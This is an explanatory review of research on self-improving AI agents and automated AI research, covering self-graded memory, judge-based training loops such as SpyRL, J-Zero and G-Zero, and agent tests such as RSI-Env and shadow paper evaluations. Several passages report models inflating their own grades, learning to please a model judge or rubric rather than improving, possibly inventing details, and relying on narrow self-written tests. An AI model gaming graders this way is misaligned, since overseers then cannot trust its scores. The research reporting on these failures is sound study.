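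Other agents have had trouble working out why they failed. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, found no consistent gain from stored experience on Toolathlon, a varied set of tool-use tasks. Hu also audited 74 tasks, chosen because agents often failed them, and found problems with the benchmark in all of them and mistakes by the agent in 35. Because of how the tasks were chosen, these counts are weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole. However, an agent that learns from such failures may try to correct mistakes it didn't make.

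### How self-grading affects stored lessons

Outside benchmarks, an agent usually has to grade the experience it stores. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied this in agents that turn questions into database queries. An agent may give a wrong query a high grade, store it, and later copy it as a successful example. They write the influence of stored example $i$ as

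$$\pi(i)\,\tau(Q_i)$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the probability that the agent retrieves the example, $Q_i$ is its stored grade, and $\tau$ is how much the agent trusts an example with that grade. An inflated grade therefore gives a wrong example more influence even if the agent retrieves examples only by their similarity to the new question.

The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% when a separate signal lowered suspicious grades without using the true answers. In this case, wrong grades made memory less helpful, but the agent still did better with it than without it. More capable model judges gave more accurate grades, but they made some of the same mistakes as the agent, so they didn't reliably identify the examples it had graded too highly.

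Recent models may depend less on official grades when they practise similar tasks repeatedly. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on manipulation tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole, with 20 episodes in each of eight series. Over the last five episodes, its average score was 71.2 without notes from the earlier episodes, 90.0 with notes written without official results, and 98.0 with notes that used those results. The model did better with official results on some tasks and worse on others. In the nut-tightening series, for example, its success rate was 60% without them and 30% with them.

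More accurate judgment doesn't always lead to better lessons, however, as the weak link between prediction accuracy and improvement in S³Gym suggested.

### Should an agent keep its lessons at all?

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, suggest storing the original attempts and their outcomes instead of lessons. The agent can then draw a lesson from similar past attempts before each task, use it once and discard it.

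An agent that keeps its own lessons can get caught in a feedback loop. A faulty lesson leads to a faulty attempt, and the agent may then draw the same lesson from that attempt. Deleting the lesson stops the agent from reusing it directly but doesn't fully break the loop, because the attempts it influenced remain in memory.

Discarding lessons beat storing them in all four direct comparisons. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% with discarded lessons and 26.7% with stored ones. The smallest was for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks (96.0% against 92.7%).

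In a wider test with three models and three benchmarks, success rates averaged 59.9% for the new method, 53.5% for storing attempts alone and 49.0% for storing lessons alone. A basic agent without memory averaged about 41%, so even storing lessons alone helped overall. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad, vague lessons hurt performance on other tasks more than specific lessons did.

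### Testing a lesson before keeping it

Another option is to keep a lesson only after it has helped. Researchers often call a stored set of instructions a skill. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents wrote skills for a task without first attempting it, and fresh agents then used them. These skills lowered success rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with no skills, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, found that libraries that test new skills before adding them usually beat libraries that accept every proposal.

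Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *GRASP*. After each batch of tasks, a model groups the agent's failures by cause and proposes up to four edits to a small skill library, each of which adds, changes or removes a skill. The system then tries each edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had passed and half of which it had failed.

Let $F$ be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now passes, and $R$ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. $F_0$ and $R_0$ are the same counts for the current library, measured again on the same tasks. The system can accept an edit only if

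$$(F-F_0)-(R-R_0)>0\quad\text{and}\quad R\le R_0$$

Suppose the current library gives $F_0=4$ and $R_0=2$, and an edit gives $F=8$ and $R=3$. The edit fixes four more tasks and breaks only one more, but the second condition rules it out. If several edits qualify, the system applies the one with the largest net gain.

On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with electronic health records, GRASP raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 40.6% to 88.8%. Without the check, the rate was 63.5% with four proposals per batch and 40.1% with one, which is no better than with no skills. The check accounts for most of the extra computing, but the extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain. When the system ran the same tests but ignored their results in choosing an edit, the rate was 67.2% or 70.8%, depending on how it chose.

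How the skill library is managed matters too. Moll and colleagues added the same check to five rival methods. All five improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar types of task, but none improved on new types, where GRASP raised success from 8.7% to 56.3%. They credit GRASP's advantage on new types of task to its limit of ten skills and its ability to rewrite or delete old ones.

GRASP's check relies on tasks with known answers, so these results don't show that an agent could validate its lessons using its own grades. The gains varied by environment. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 23.3% to 51.7% on household tasks and from 20.7% to 41.3% on simulated shopping, but only from 65.6% to 70.6% on database tasks. On operating-system tasks it went from 48.6% to 49.5%, which is within the variation between runs. Moll and colleagues attribute this flat result to the open-ended choice of actions. A skill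 helps only if the same kind of mistake recurs, which is less likely when there are many ways to attempt each task.

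## Can a loop work on tasks with no checkable answer?

Self-improvement loops can work on tasks with no checkable answer, at least for short pieces of writing. They have produced better stories, summaries and chat replies, although no program can check whether these are good. Each loop relied on a substitute for the missing answer, such as the outcome of a game or a model's judgment. A model can get better at the substitute without getting better at the task, and in most of these experiments another model also graded the final test.

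### The verifier's law

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Jason Wei, in the 2025 blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He calls this the verifier's law, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. In his account, the ideal task has five properties:

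1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

A new diet fails on the second point, because anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that is healthy. Wei adds that preparation, such as writing test cases for a programming problem, can make a task easier to verify. His law is about the task, while the generation-verification gap also depends on the model that does the judging.

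Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved them. But he also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular, so few popular benchmarks could contradict the law. Karpathy similarly claims that a neural network can learn to do a job extremely well if the job is verifiable.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed studies of self-play and found them concentrated in checkable domains. They attribute this to the verifier's law. This concentration may also arise because clear results are easier to publish in mathematics or code, so it is weak evidence that loops fail elsewhere.

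### Turning the task into a game

One way around the problem is to add a question that has a known answer. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call the rewards from such a question "self-verifiable". Their system, SpyRL, borrows from the party game *Who Is the Spy?*

In the summarising version, five copies of a model summarise the same report. Four see the full text, while the fifth, the spy, sees it with 20% masked. Each copy then reads all five summaries and votes for the likely spy. The spy's identity is known, so every vote can be checked. A correct vote scores 1 and any other vote scores 0.

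The votes also determine the rewards for writing. Let $m_u$ be the number of votes against the spy, $m_j$ the number against ordinary player $j$, and $\bar m$ the average for the four ordinary players. The writing rewards are

$$r_{\text{spy}}=-\beta(m_u-\bar m),\qquad r_j=\frac{\beta}{4}(m_u-\bar m)-\lambda(m_j-\bar m)$$

where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets two. With both constants set to 1, the spy's reward is −2.5, the suspected player's is −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. The rewards always add up to zero.

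Only the votes have a checkable answer. The writers' reward still depends on a model's judgment of their work, and Wang and colleagues label it non-verifiable in their description of the algorithm. In the story version, voters have instructions to look for clichés, weak structure, a lack of deeper meaning and departures from the prompt. They act much like a model judge with a list of criteria, except that they also train on a question with a right answer.

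That question is about missing information, which is only part of quality. If every voter found the spy, the four ordinary players would all get the same reward, however different their summaries were. Their rewards differ only when voters make mistakes. The spy also earns more by filling the masked gap convincingly, which could teach the model to invent details. The tests of the summaries compared overall quality and wording, so they might not reveal invented details.

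### Did people prefer the results?

The table shows how often, in percent, each grader preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's writing to the untrained model's. The summaries column is an average over five benchmarks.

| Grader | Summaries | Stories, WritingPrompts | Stories, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 81.3 | 75.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 79.8 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| People | – | 80.0 | 85.0 |

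The human grades are good evidence that the stories improved. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous responses to 400 prompts, and neither they nor the two model graders supplied any of the training signal. But each prompt had only one evaluator, so the results don't show how often people would agree.

The evidence for the summaries is weaker because no people graded them. It consists of the two model judges' preferences and a rise in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary. On government reports, this score rose from 30.2 to 36.7.

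The human grades also provide a check on GPT-4o's judgments. When GPT-4o judged a SpyRL story to be better overall, people agreed 91.0% of the time, and it chose 93.8% of the SpyRL stories that people preferred. But SpyRL won about 78% of the human comparisons, so a judge that always chose SpyRL would have been right about 78% of the time. These figures imply that GPT-4o chose the SpyRL story in about a third of the cases where people preferred the other one. Errors in the other direction partly offset these, so the overall win rate was only slightly too high.

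SpyRL also did far better at writing than R-Zero and Absolute Zero, but only SpyRL had trained on summarising and storytelling, so the comparison is weak evidence about the game itself. When Wang and colleagues trained a SpyRL model on the maths version of the game instead, GPT-4o preferred its stories to the untrained model's only 40.9% of the time. R-Zero's figures were 48.8% and 46.5% on the two story benchmarks. The game's main contribution is to make writing practice possible without reference answers.

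The game's design seems to matter. In the maths version, players write and solve a problem based on a passage, and the result can be measured on benchmarks with known answers. Accuracy on one of these rose from 68.2% to 79.5% with the full method, but only to 72.3% when the voters didn't learn and 71.6% when there was no spy. Training the writers and voters at the same time instead of in turn lowered accuracy to 53.1%. Wang and colleagues think untrained voters gave misleading rewards, which made the writing worse and left the voters with less to learn from.

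### Ranking solutions by a measured score

Some tasks have no known best answer, but a program can still measure how good an answer is. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A program can check that a route visits every city once and add up its length, even if nobody knows the shortest route.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve problems of this kind from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Its method, RiVER, has a model write 16 programs for each problem and runs them all on the same ten hidden test cases. Scoring the programs separates attempts that pass-or-fail grading would treat alike, so the model can learn from more groups of attempts.

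Using the scores directly as rewards causes two problems. A test case with scores in the thousands can outweigh one with scores in the tens, even if the second is better at separating good programs from bad ones. A mediocre program can also outweigh a better one by appearing more often. If the best program has a weight of 1 in the model's update, five versions of a mediocre one with a weight of 0.3 each have more influence in total, at 1.5.

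RiVER therefore ranks the programs separately on each test case. A program with rank $r$ gets the reward

$$s=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it fails to produce a valid output}\\ 1 & \text{if } r=1\\ \min\!\big(1,\max\!\big(0,\tfrac{15-r}{13}\big)\big)-\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The winner gets 1, the runner-up 0.5 and the last valid program −0.5. Two programs that tie for first place share a rank of 1.5 and get 0.5 each, so the model gains less from copies of the same idea. The final reward is the average over the ten test cases.

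The table compares RiVER with training on the raw scores. ALE-Bench consists of other AtCoder contests of the same kind, and the remaining columns show the percentage of ordinary programming problems solved.

| Model and training | ALE-Bench rating | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 845 | 56.1 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, raw scores | 903 | 56.7 | 49.3 | 40.2 |
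| Qwen3-8B, RiVER | 987 | 58.3 | 51.4 | 43.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, untrained | 805 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, raw scores | 886 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 32.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, RiVER | 962 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 34.3 |

Programs graded the answers in both training and testing, so the models could not have raised their scores by flattering a judge. Training on only twelve problems produced small but consistent gains on ordinary problems. Training on raw scores also improved GLM-Z1-9B on all three benchmarks, by 4.1 points on one of them. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that training on raw scores doesn't carry over to ordinary problems therefore holds for Qwen3-8B but not for GLM-Z1-9B.

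Ranking helps only when a program can compute the score, and the model learns to optimize only what the score includes. People also wrote the contest problems and their scoring programs. RiVER works without a correct answer, but it still needs a reliable measure of quality, which short stories lack.

### Giving the judge a rubric

When no program can measure quality, developers can try to make the loop's model judge more reliable. They often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and then train the model on the judge's grades.

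Yu and colleagues tested how much rubrics help judges on 150 comparisons where length, formatting or tone tends to mislead them. Without a rubric, the nine judges averaged between 36% and 54% correct, so most did no better than guessing. With a rubric, they averaged between 64% and 84%. GPT-5.1 went from 54% to 75%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 36% to 75%.

These comparisons were meant to be difficult, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary responses. But training can make such cases more common. If a judge overrates long or confident answers, a model trained on its grades will produce more of them. Even the best judge with a rubric got 16% of the comparisons wrong, so a model could learn to score well on the rubric instead of writing better.

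Wang and colleagues compared SpyRL with models trained on rubric grades. SpyRL's stories won 59.3% and 56.2% of comparisons on the two benchmarks when the rubric grades came from Qwen3.5-27B, but only 48.9% and 48.2% when they came from GPT-4o. The rubric grading cost about $200 with Qwen and $900 with GPT-4o. SpyRL needed no outside judge, but it trained for 100 iterations, twice as many as the rubric models.

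The GPT-4o comparison used GPT-4o both to train the rubric-trained model and to judge the results. That model may have done well partly because it had learned to produce answers GPT-4o rates highly, so the near-tie could understate SpyRL's quality. GPT-4o's verdicts alone can't show by how much. The human evaluation could have settled this, but it didn't include the rubric-trained models.

### Training the judge along with the solver

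A fixed judge can also become too weak. Once the solver's responses are all good enough to get similar grades, the solver can no longer learn from those grades. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by training the judge in the same loop.

Their proposer writes requests that get the solver low grades, and the solver learns to raise its grades. The judge then learns from pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

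- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same request, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

If $J(x,y)$ is the judge's score for response $y$ to request $x$, training minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the response that should be better, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The judge's own opinion doesn't decide which response is which, so it can't simply reinforce its own mistakes.

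The assumptions behind the pairs can still be wrong. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses in each round. In the first round, it chose the solver's answer over the proposer's 87.9% of the time, but chose the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time. Each type of pair made up half of the training data, so only about 55% of the first round's labels matched Claude's choices. The assembled answers won more than half of their comparisons from the fourth round on, and later 70% to 80%, as the solver got better at the subtasks.

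The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The checkable benchmarks cover maths, general reasoning and following precise instructions, and the open-ended ones cover chat and creative writing.

| Training | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| *J-Zero* with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| *J-Zero* | 54.4 | 20.8 |

*J-Zero* kept improving for all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran, while R-Zero peaked after two. The version of J-Zero with a fixed judge improved about as much as the full version for around three rounds, then levelled off. This supports the idea that the judge has to improve too, though most of the total gain came without training the judge.

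The comparison with R-Zero is not entirely fair. Chu and colleagues describe *J-Zero* as using no data, but its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained on a large set of preferences to score responses. R-Zero had no such help. The fixed-judge version started with the same judge, so it is the better baseline.

Qwen3.6-27B and gemma-4-31B-it graded the open-ended tests. Neither had supplied the training grades, so the solver can't have scored well just by learning one judge's quirks. But different judges can share a bias toward polished or confident writing, and no people checked the results. About two thirds of the open-ended gain came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. On Arena-Hard, which compares responses with stronger models' responses, the trained model still won less than 5% of the time.

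Other evidence suggests that the model did more than learn to please the judge. Scores also rose on benchmarks with checkable answers, and the judge's accuracy on an independent test of judging rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain on that test, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs in which the better response has the plainer style.

There are two more reasons for caution. Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its benchmark scores began to fall and reported the best version before that, so they chose the model partly by its scores on the same tests they used to evaluate it. With Llama-3.2-3B as the solver, the open-ended average rose by only 0.35 points.

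### Learning from hints without a judge

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as R-Zero, uses no judge during training. The proposer writes a request and a short hint. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it, then learns to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. The hope is that it will eventually write such answers without a hint.

The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's view of its first answer. For a request $q$, a hint $h$ and an unaided answer with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the change is

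$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big]$$

This is large when the hint makes the original answer look much less likely. The proposer loses reward for long hints and repeated requests.

The formula measures how much a hint changes the answer, whether or not the change improves it. A hint with the wrong date for a historical event could shift the answer as much as one with the correct date. Huang and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible policy under idealised conditions, but the guarantee weakens as more of the hinted answers are worse.

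The proposer's reward also conflicts with what seems to help the solver. The proposer gets a higher reward for larger changes, but the solver trains only on the half of the pairs with the smallest changes. When Huang and colleagues trained it on the other half, the average over all their tests was 34.0, compared with 35.0 for the usual half and 33.95 for the untrained model. They suspect that hints with large effects often give the answer away. The differences are small, so this explanation is tentative.

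After two rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base was slightly better at following precise instructions, and its score on one set of competition maths problems rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. These tests have checkable answers. On AlpacaEval, the one open-ended test, its score fell from 8.9 to 8.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead improved on AlpacaEval, from 24.1 to 27.9, and barely changed in maths.

A third model, Qwen3-235B, graded AlpacaEval in those experiments. It had no role in training, so its scores avoid the overlap that affects GPT-4o's grading of rubric training. The results may still depend heavily on the grader and setup. When Chu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.6-27B as the grader, the same untrained Qwen model scored 12.9 instead of 8.9, and *G-Zero* raised its score to 18.4 instead of lowering it. Their training runs may have differed too, but support for the method is weak when two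 teams find opposite effects.

### Bringing in outside material

A loop can also draw on documents people have written. Chu and colleagues cite SPICE, a 2025 system for self-play on a collection of documents, as an example of a loop that finds new tasks in existing text. If the proposer can read a passage and the solver can't, the passage can supply an answer to compare with the solver's. That answer depends less on what the model has already learned, though the proposer can still misread the passage or ask an ambiguous question.

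Outside material can also make tasks more varied, which may reduce the repetition that set in when R-Zero's proposer worked alone. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests under different conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12.0 kinds and GPT-5.5 produced 11.1. The best way to use the 175 human-written tasks from *Self-Instruct* gave 29.1, more than the 20.0 in the human tasks themselves. Yu and colleagues measured only variety, so the experiment doesn't show whether a solver would learn more from the requests.

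SpyRL's gains also depended on outside material, since its players worked from government reports and human-written story prompts. When Wang and colleagues switched to a collection of medical papers, SpyRL improved summaries of scientific articles too, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries about 70% of the time. Chu and colleagues object that such loops remain tied to the material they start from.

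Checking against a document also works only for questions that the document answers. It can show that a summary left out a main finding, but not whether a new research idea is worth pursuing. Yu and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to reward novelty or scientific impact, and that the right standard in research may become clear only after many experiments.

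## What do leading AI systems achieve when given only a broad goal?

Given a broad goal, leading AI systems can do most of the practical work, such as writing code, training models and running experiments. But in tests from the second half of 2026, they made little or uneven progress when they also had to choose what to work on and how to measure success. They did much better when people gave them a score to raise.

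Most of the loops described so far used small models, which might have stalled only because they were weak. Tests of stronger systems help show whether the same problems remain.

### Improving an AI system without a named target

The newest test, *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026), started with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, in a very basic scaffold. An agent could retrain the model, rewrite the scaffold or do both, in ten rounds of up to three hours each. In some runs the agent was the system itself, and each new version took over the next round. In others, the agent was GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, which stayed unchanged.

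Qu and colleagues told the agent either to improve the system in any way it chose or to improve the system's reasoning, knowledge or tool use. They named no benchmark, so the agent had to write its own tests. They then measured the results on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science questions), AIME 2026 (competition maths), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table shows scores in percent.

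| Goal | Improved by | Science | Maths | Command line | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | – | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Anything | Itself | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Anything | GPT-6 Astra | 70.7 | 60.0 | 11.2 | 79.8 |
| Reasoning | Itself | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 68.7 | 46.7 | 10.1 | 78.6 |
| Tool use | Itself | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
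| Tool use | GPT-6 Astra | 66.2 | 53.3 | 9.0 | 82.6 |
| Knowledge | Itself | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge | GPT-6 Astra | 67.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 82.0 |

The instructions also told the agent to preserve the system's other abilities, but all twelve runs, including four by GPT-5.6 Sol, ended below the starting score on at least one benchmark. Seven of the eight runs by the two leading models lowered the system's average score across the four benchmarks. When GPT-5.6 Sol was free to improve anything, it lowered all four scores, including maths, which fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

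Many of these differences could be chance, since each setting had only one run. The maths test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The self-improving system's gain on command-line tasks, from 12.4% to 14.6%, is a difference of two tasks. The knowledge run's 12-point drop in science is less likely to be chance, because that test has 198 questions.

The goal was also a poor predictor of which skills improved. The self-improving system's maths score rose most when its goal was tool use and didn't change when its goal was reasoning.

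Surprisingly, the leading models did worse than the self-improving system. GPT-5.6 Sol used only about 1.2 of its 30 hours and GPT-6 Astra used 4 to 7, while the self-improving system used 25 to 29. Qu and colleagues think the leading models may have done worse partly because they used so little of their time and partly because none of their final versions included a retrained model. But retraining can't be essential, because two of the self-improving runs made gains by changing only the scaffold.

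The knowledge run is the clearest example of one improvement building on another. The system first rewrote its scaffold, which raised its factual accuracy from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model on them, which raised accuracy to 88.0%.

By the end of the same run, the science score had fallen by 12 points. The loop was not designed to catch this, because a new version replaced the old one if it loaded and ran, whether or not it was better. Comparing versions before accepting a change helped the Atari agents and GRASP, and a similar check might have helped here.

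### Does benchmark feedback help?

Qu and colleagues also ran versions in which the agent knew the target benchmark and could ask for its score. With this information, the self-improving system scored 18.0% on command-line tasks, compared with 14.6% when its goal was to improve at tool use. In maths it scored 60.0%, compared with 53.3% when its goal was to improve at reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from feedback in maths, scoring 70.0%, compared with 56.7% under the broad goal.

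On factual questions, however, the self-improving system fell to 65.6% when given an accurate score as feedback, far below both its starting score and the 88.0% it had reached without feedback. Each setting was run only once, so it is unclear whether the feedback caused the drop or that run just went badly.

### Vaguer goals and hidden tests

*Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested even vaguer goals, such as "become a better physicist". The agent had to decide what the goal meant, choose data and training methods, and build its own tests. It could change a model's parameters or scaffold. Experts wrote 520 test questions covering six goals, and the agent never saw them.

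In these August experiments, agents routinely completed the training and editing steps, but retraining the model produced few gains, and those were unstable. The best scaffold an agent produced did worse than the human-engineered Qwen-Agent.

Wu and colleagues found that agents often trained on data that didn't match the goal and relied on narrow tests they had written themselves. Scores on these tests could rise without any gain on the hidden questions, and further training could erase earlier improvements. Small models had similar problems with self-written tests.

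### Improving a training algorithm

Agents also struggle when people choose the problem but leave the method open. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents ten research projects, each with code for training or modifying a model. The agent had four hours on one GPU to improve each algorithm, with a quick test to guide it. A fixed program then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model on a measure the agent couldn't use while working.

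The ten projects use different measures, so Chi and colleagues put them on a common scale. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. If $x$ is the new result, $x_b$ the original result and $x^*$ a perfect one, an improvement scores

$$\sigma=0.1+0.9\,\frac{\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_b)}{\varphi(x^*)-\varphi(x_b)}$$

where $\varphi$ converts the measure to a suitable scale. For example, one project removes parameters from a language model while trying to keep its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and $\varphi$ is minus its logarithm. The best agents reduced perplexity from 53.4 to 13.0, which scores 0.42.

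Six models, run at various levels of reasoning effort, averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent ended with something worse than the original algorithm or with no usable result.

The averages are low partly because the scale is demanding. A perfect score on the perplexity task would require predicting every word of real text with certainty, which no model can do. The benchmark also has no human scores, so we can't tell whether an expert with four hours would do better.

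According to a language model's classification, 141 of the agents' 263 submissions changed only how the training ran, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example by using a different loss or different data. This second group averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first. Stronger models made such changes more often, so the changes may not account for the whole difference.

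More reasoning effort led agents to try more ambitious changes. As effort increased from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The most complete success was on a board puzzle. The original algorithm used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of the test cases. Several agents solved all of them by generating many boards, computing the best move at each step, and training the model to imitate those moves. This method produced correct answers in bulk, which is rarely possible in open-ended research.

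### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question from an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as a conference submission. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers already knew the problem well.

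The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how language models adopt different personas and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. Both reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments and found the writing hard to follow. But they thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

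The agents gave up on those ideas too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration for the persona question but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches to the detection problem and abandoned them all within fourteen hours, usually after small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

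The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that other research agents also explore a narrower range of questions than people do, and that teams of agents do worse than their best member. Many of the tests it covers used older models.

### Knowing that a paper is bad

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the papers, and a separate copy reviewed each draft without seeing the rest of the work. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewing copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. The agents usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach.

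They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Noticing a problem and knowing what to do about it seem to be separate skills here, as in S³Gym. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents failed because of poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into one view.

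The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU machines and produced complete papers with almost no technical help. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

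### How far do the shadow evaluations generalise?

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had found no answer.

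The agent lost some context when a software fault reset its session, which happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other. The team repeated the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool to see whether the setup was to blame. That agent found a more realistic dataset but still made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

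Better scaffolding may help, but a leading model couldn't easily produce it. The team asked Claude Fable 5 to revise the scaffold to prevent the failures they had seen in some pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems.

Claude Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers.

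### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a different test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents a measurable goal but asked them to find a new idea. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its own mistakes. That technique came from a recent paper the agents had never seen.

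As of October, the best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This result covers only one technique, so it doesn't establish how agents would do in general. The agents could test their ideas against a score, so a lack of measurable feedback can't fully explain the result.

### When people choose the problem and the score

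Agents have beaten researchers on some problems that people set up for them. One of these is weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{J_{\text{trained}}-J_{\text{weak}}}{J_{\text{strong}}-J_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $J_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's score, $J_{\text{strong}}$ is the strong model's score after training on true answers, and $J_{\text{trained}}$ is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels. A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true answers.

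In an Anthropic experiment reported by The Decoder, two researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) score of 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results, but people had chosen the problem and the measure.

The agents' success with open models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters did not carry over to a larger model. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, performance rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The agents may have found methods that worked only for the small models or the particular tests.

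In a newer study from August, Anthropic (2026) had more success with transfer. Its agents trained models to avoid problems such as deception and flattery. After six hours of trying changes and keeping those that raised the score, the agents on average beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents.

The agents had an important advantage in this comparison because they could keep revising their ideas as results came in, while each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a single idea. The result is good evidence that repeated trials can beat an expert's first proposal, but not that the agents had better judgment.

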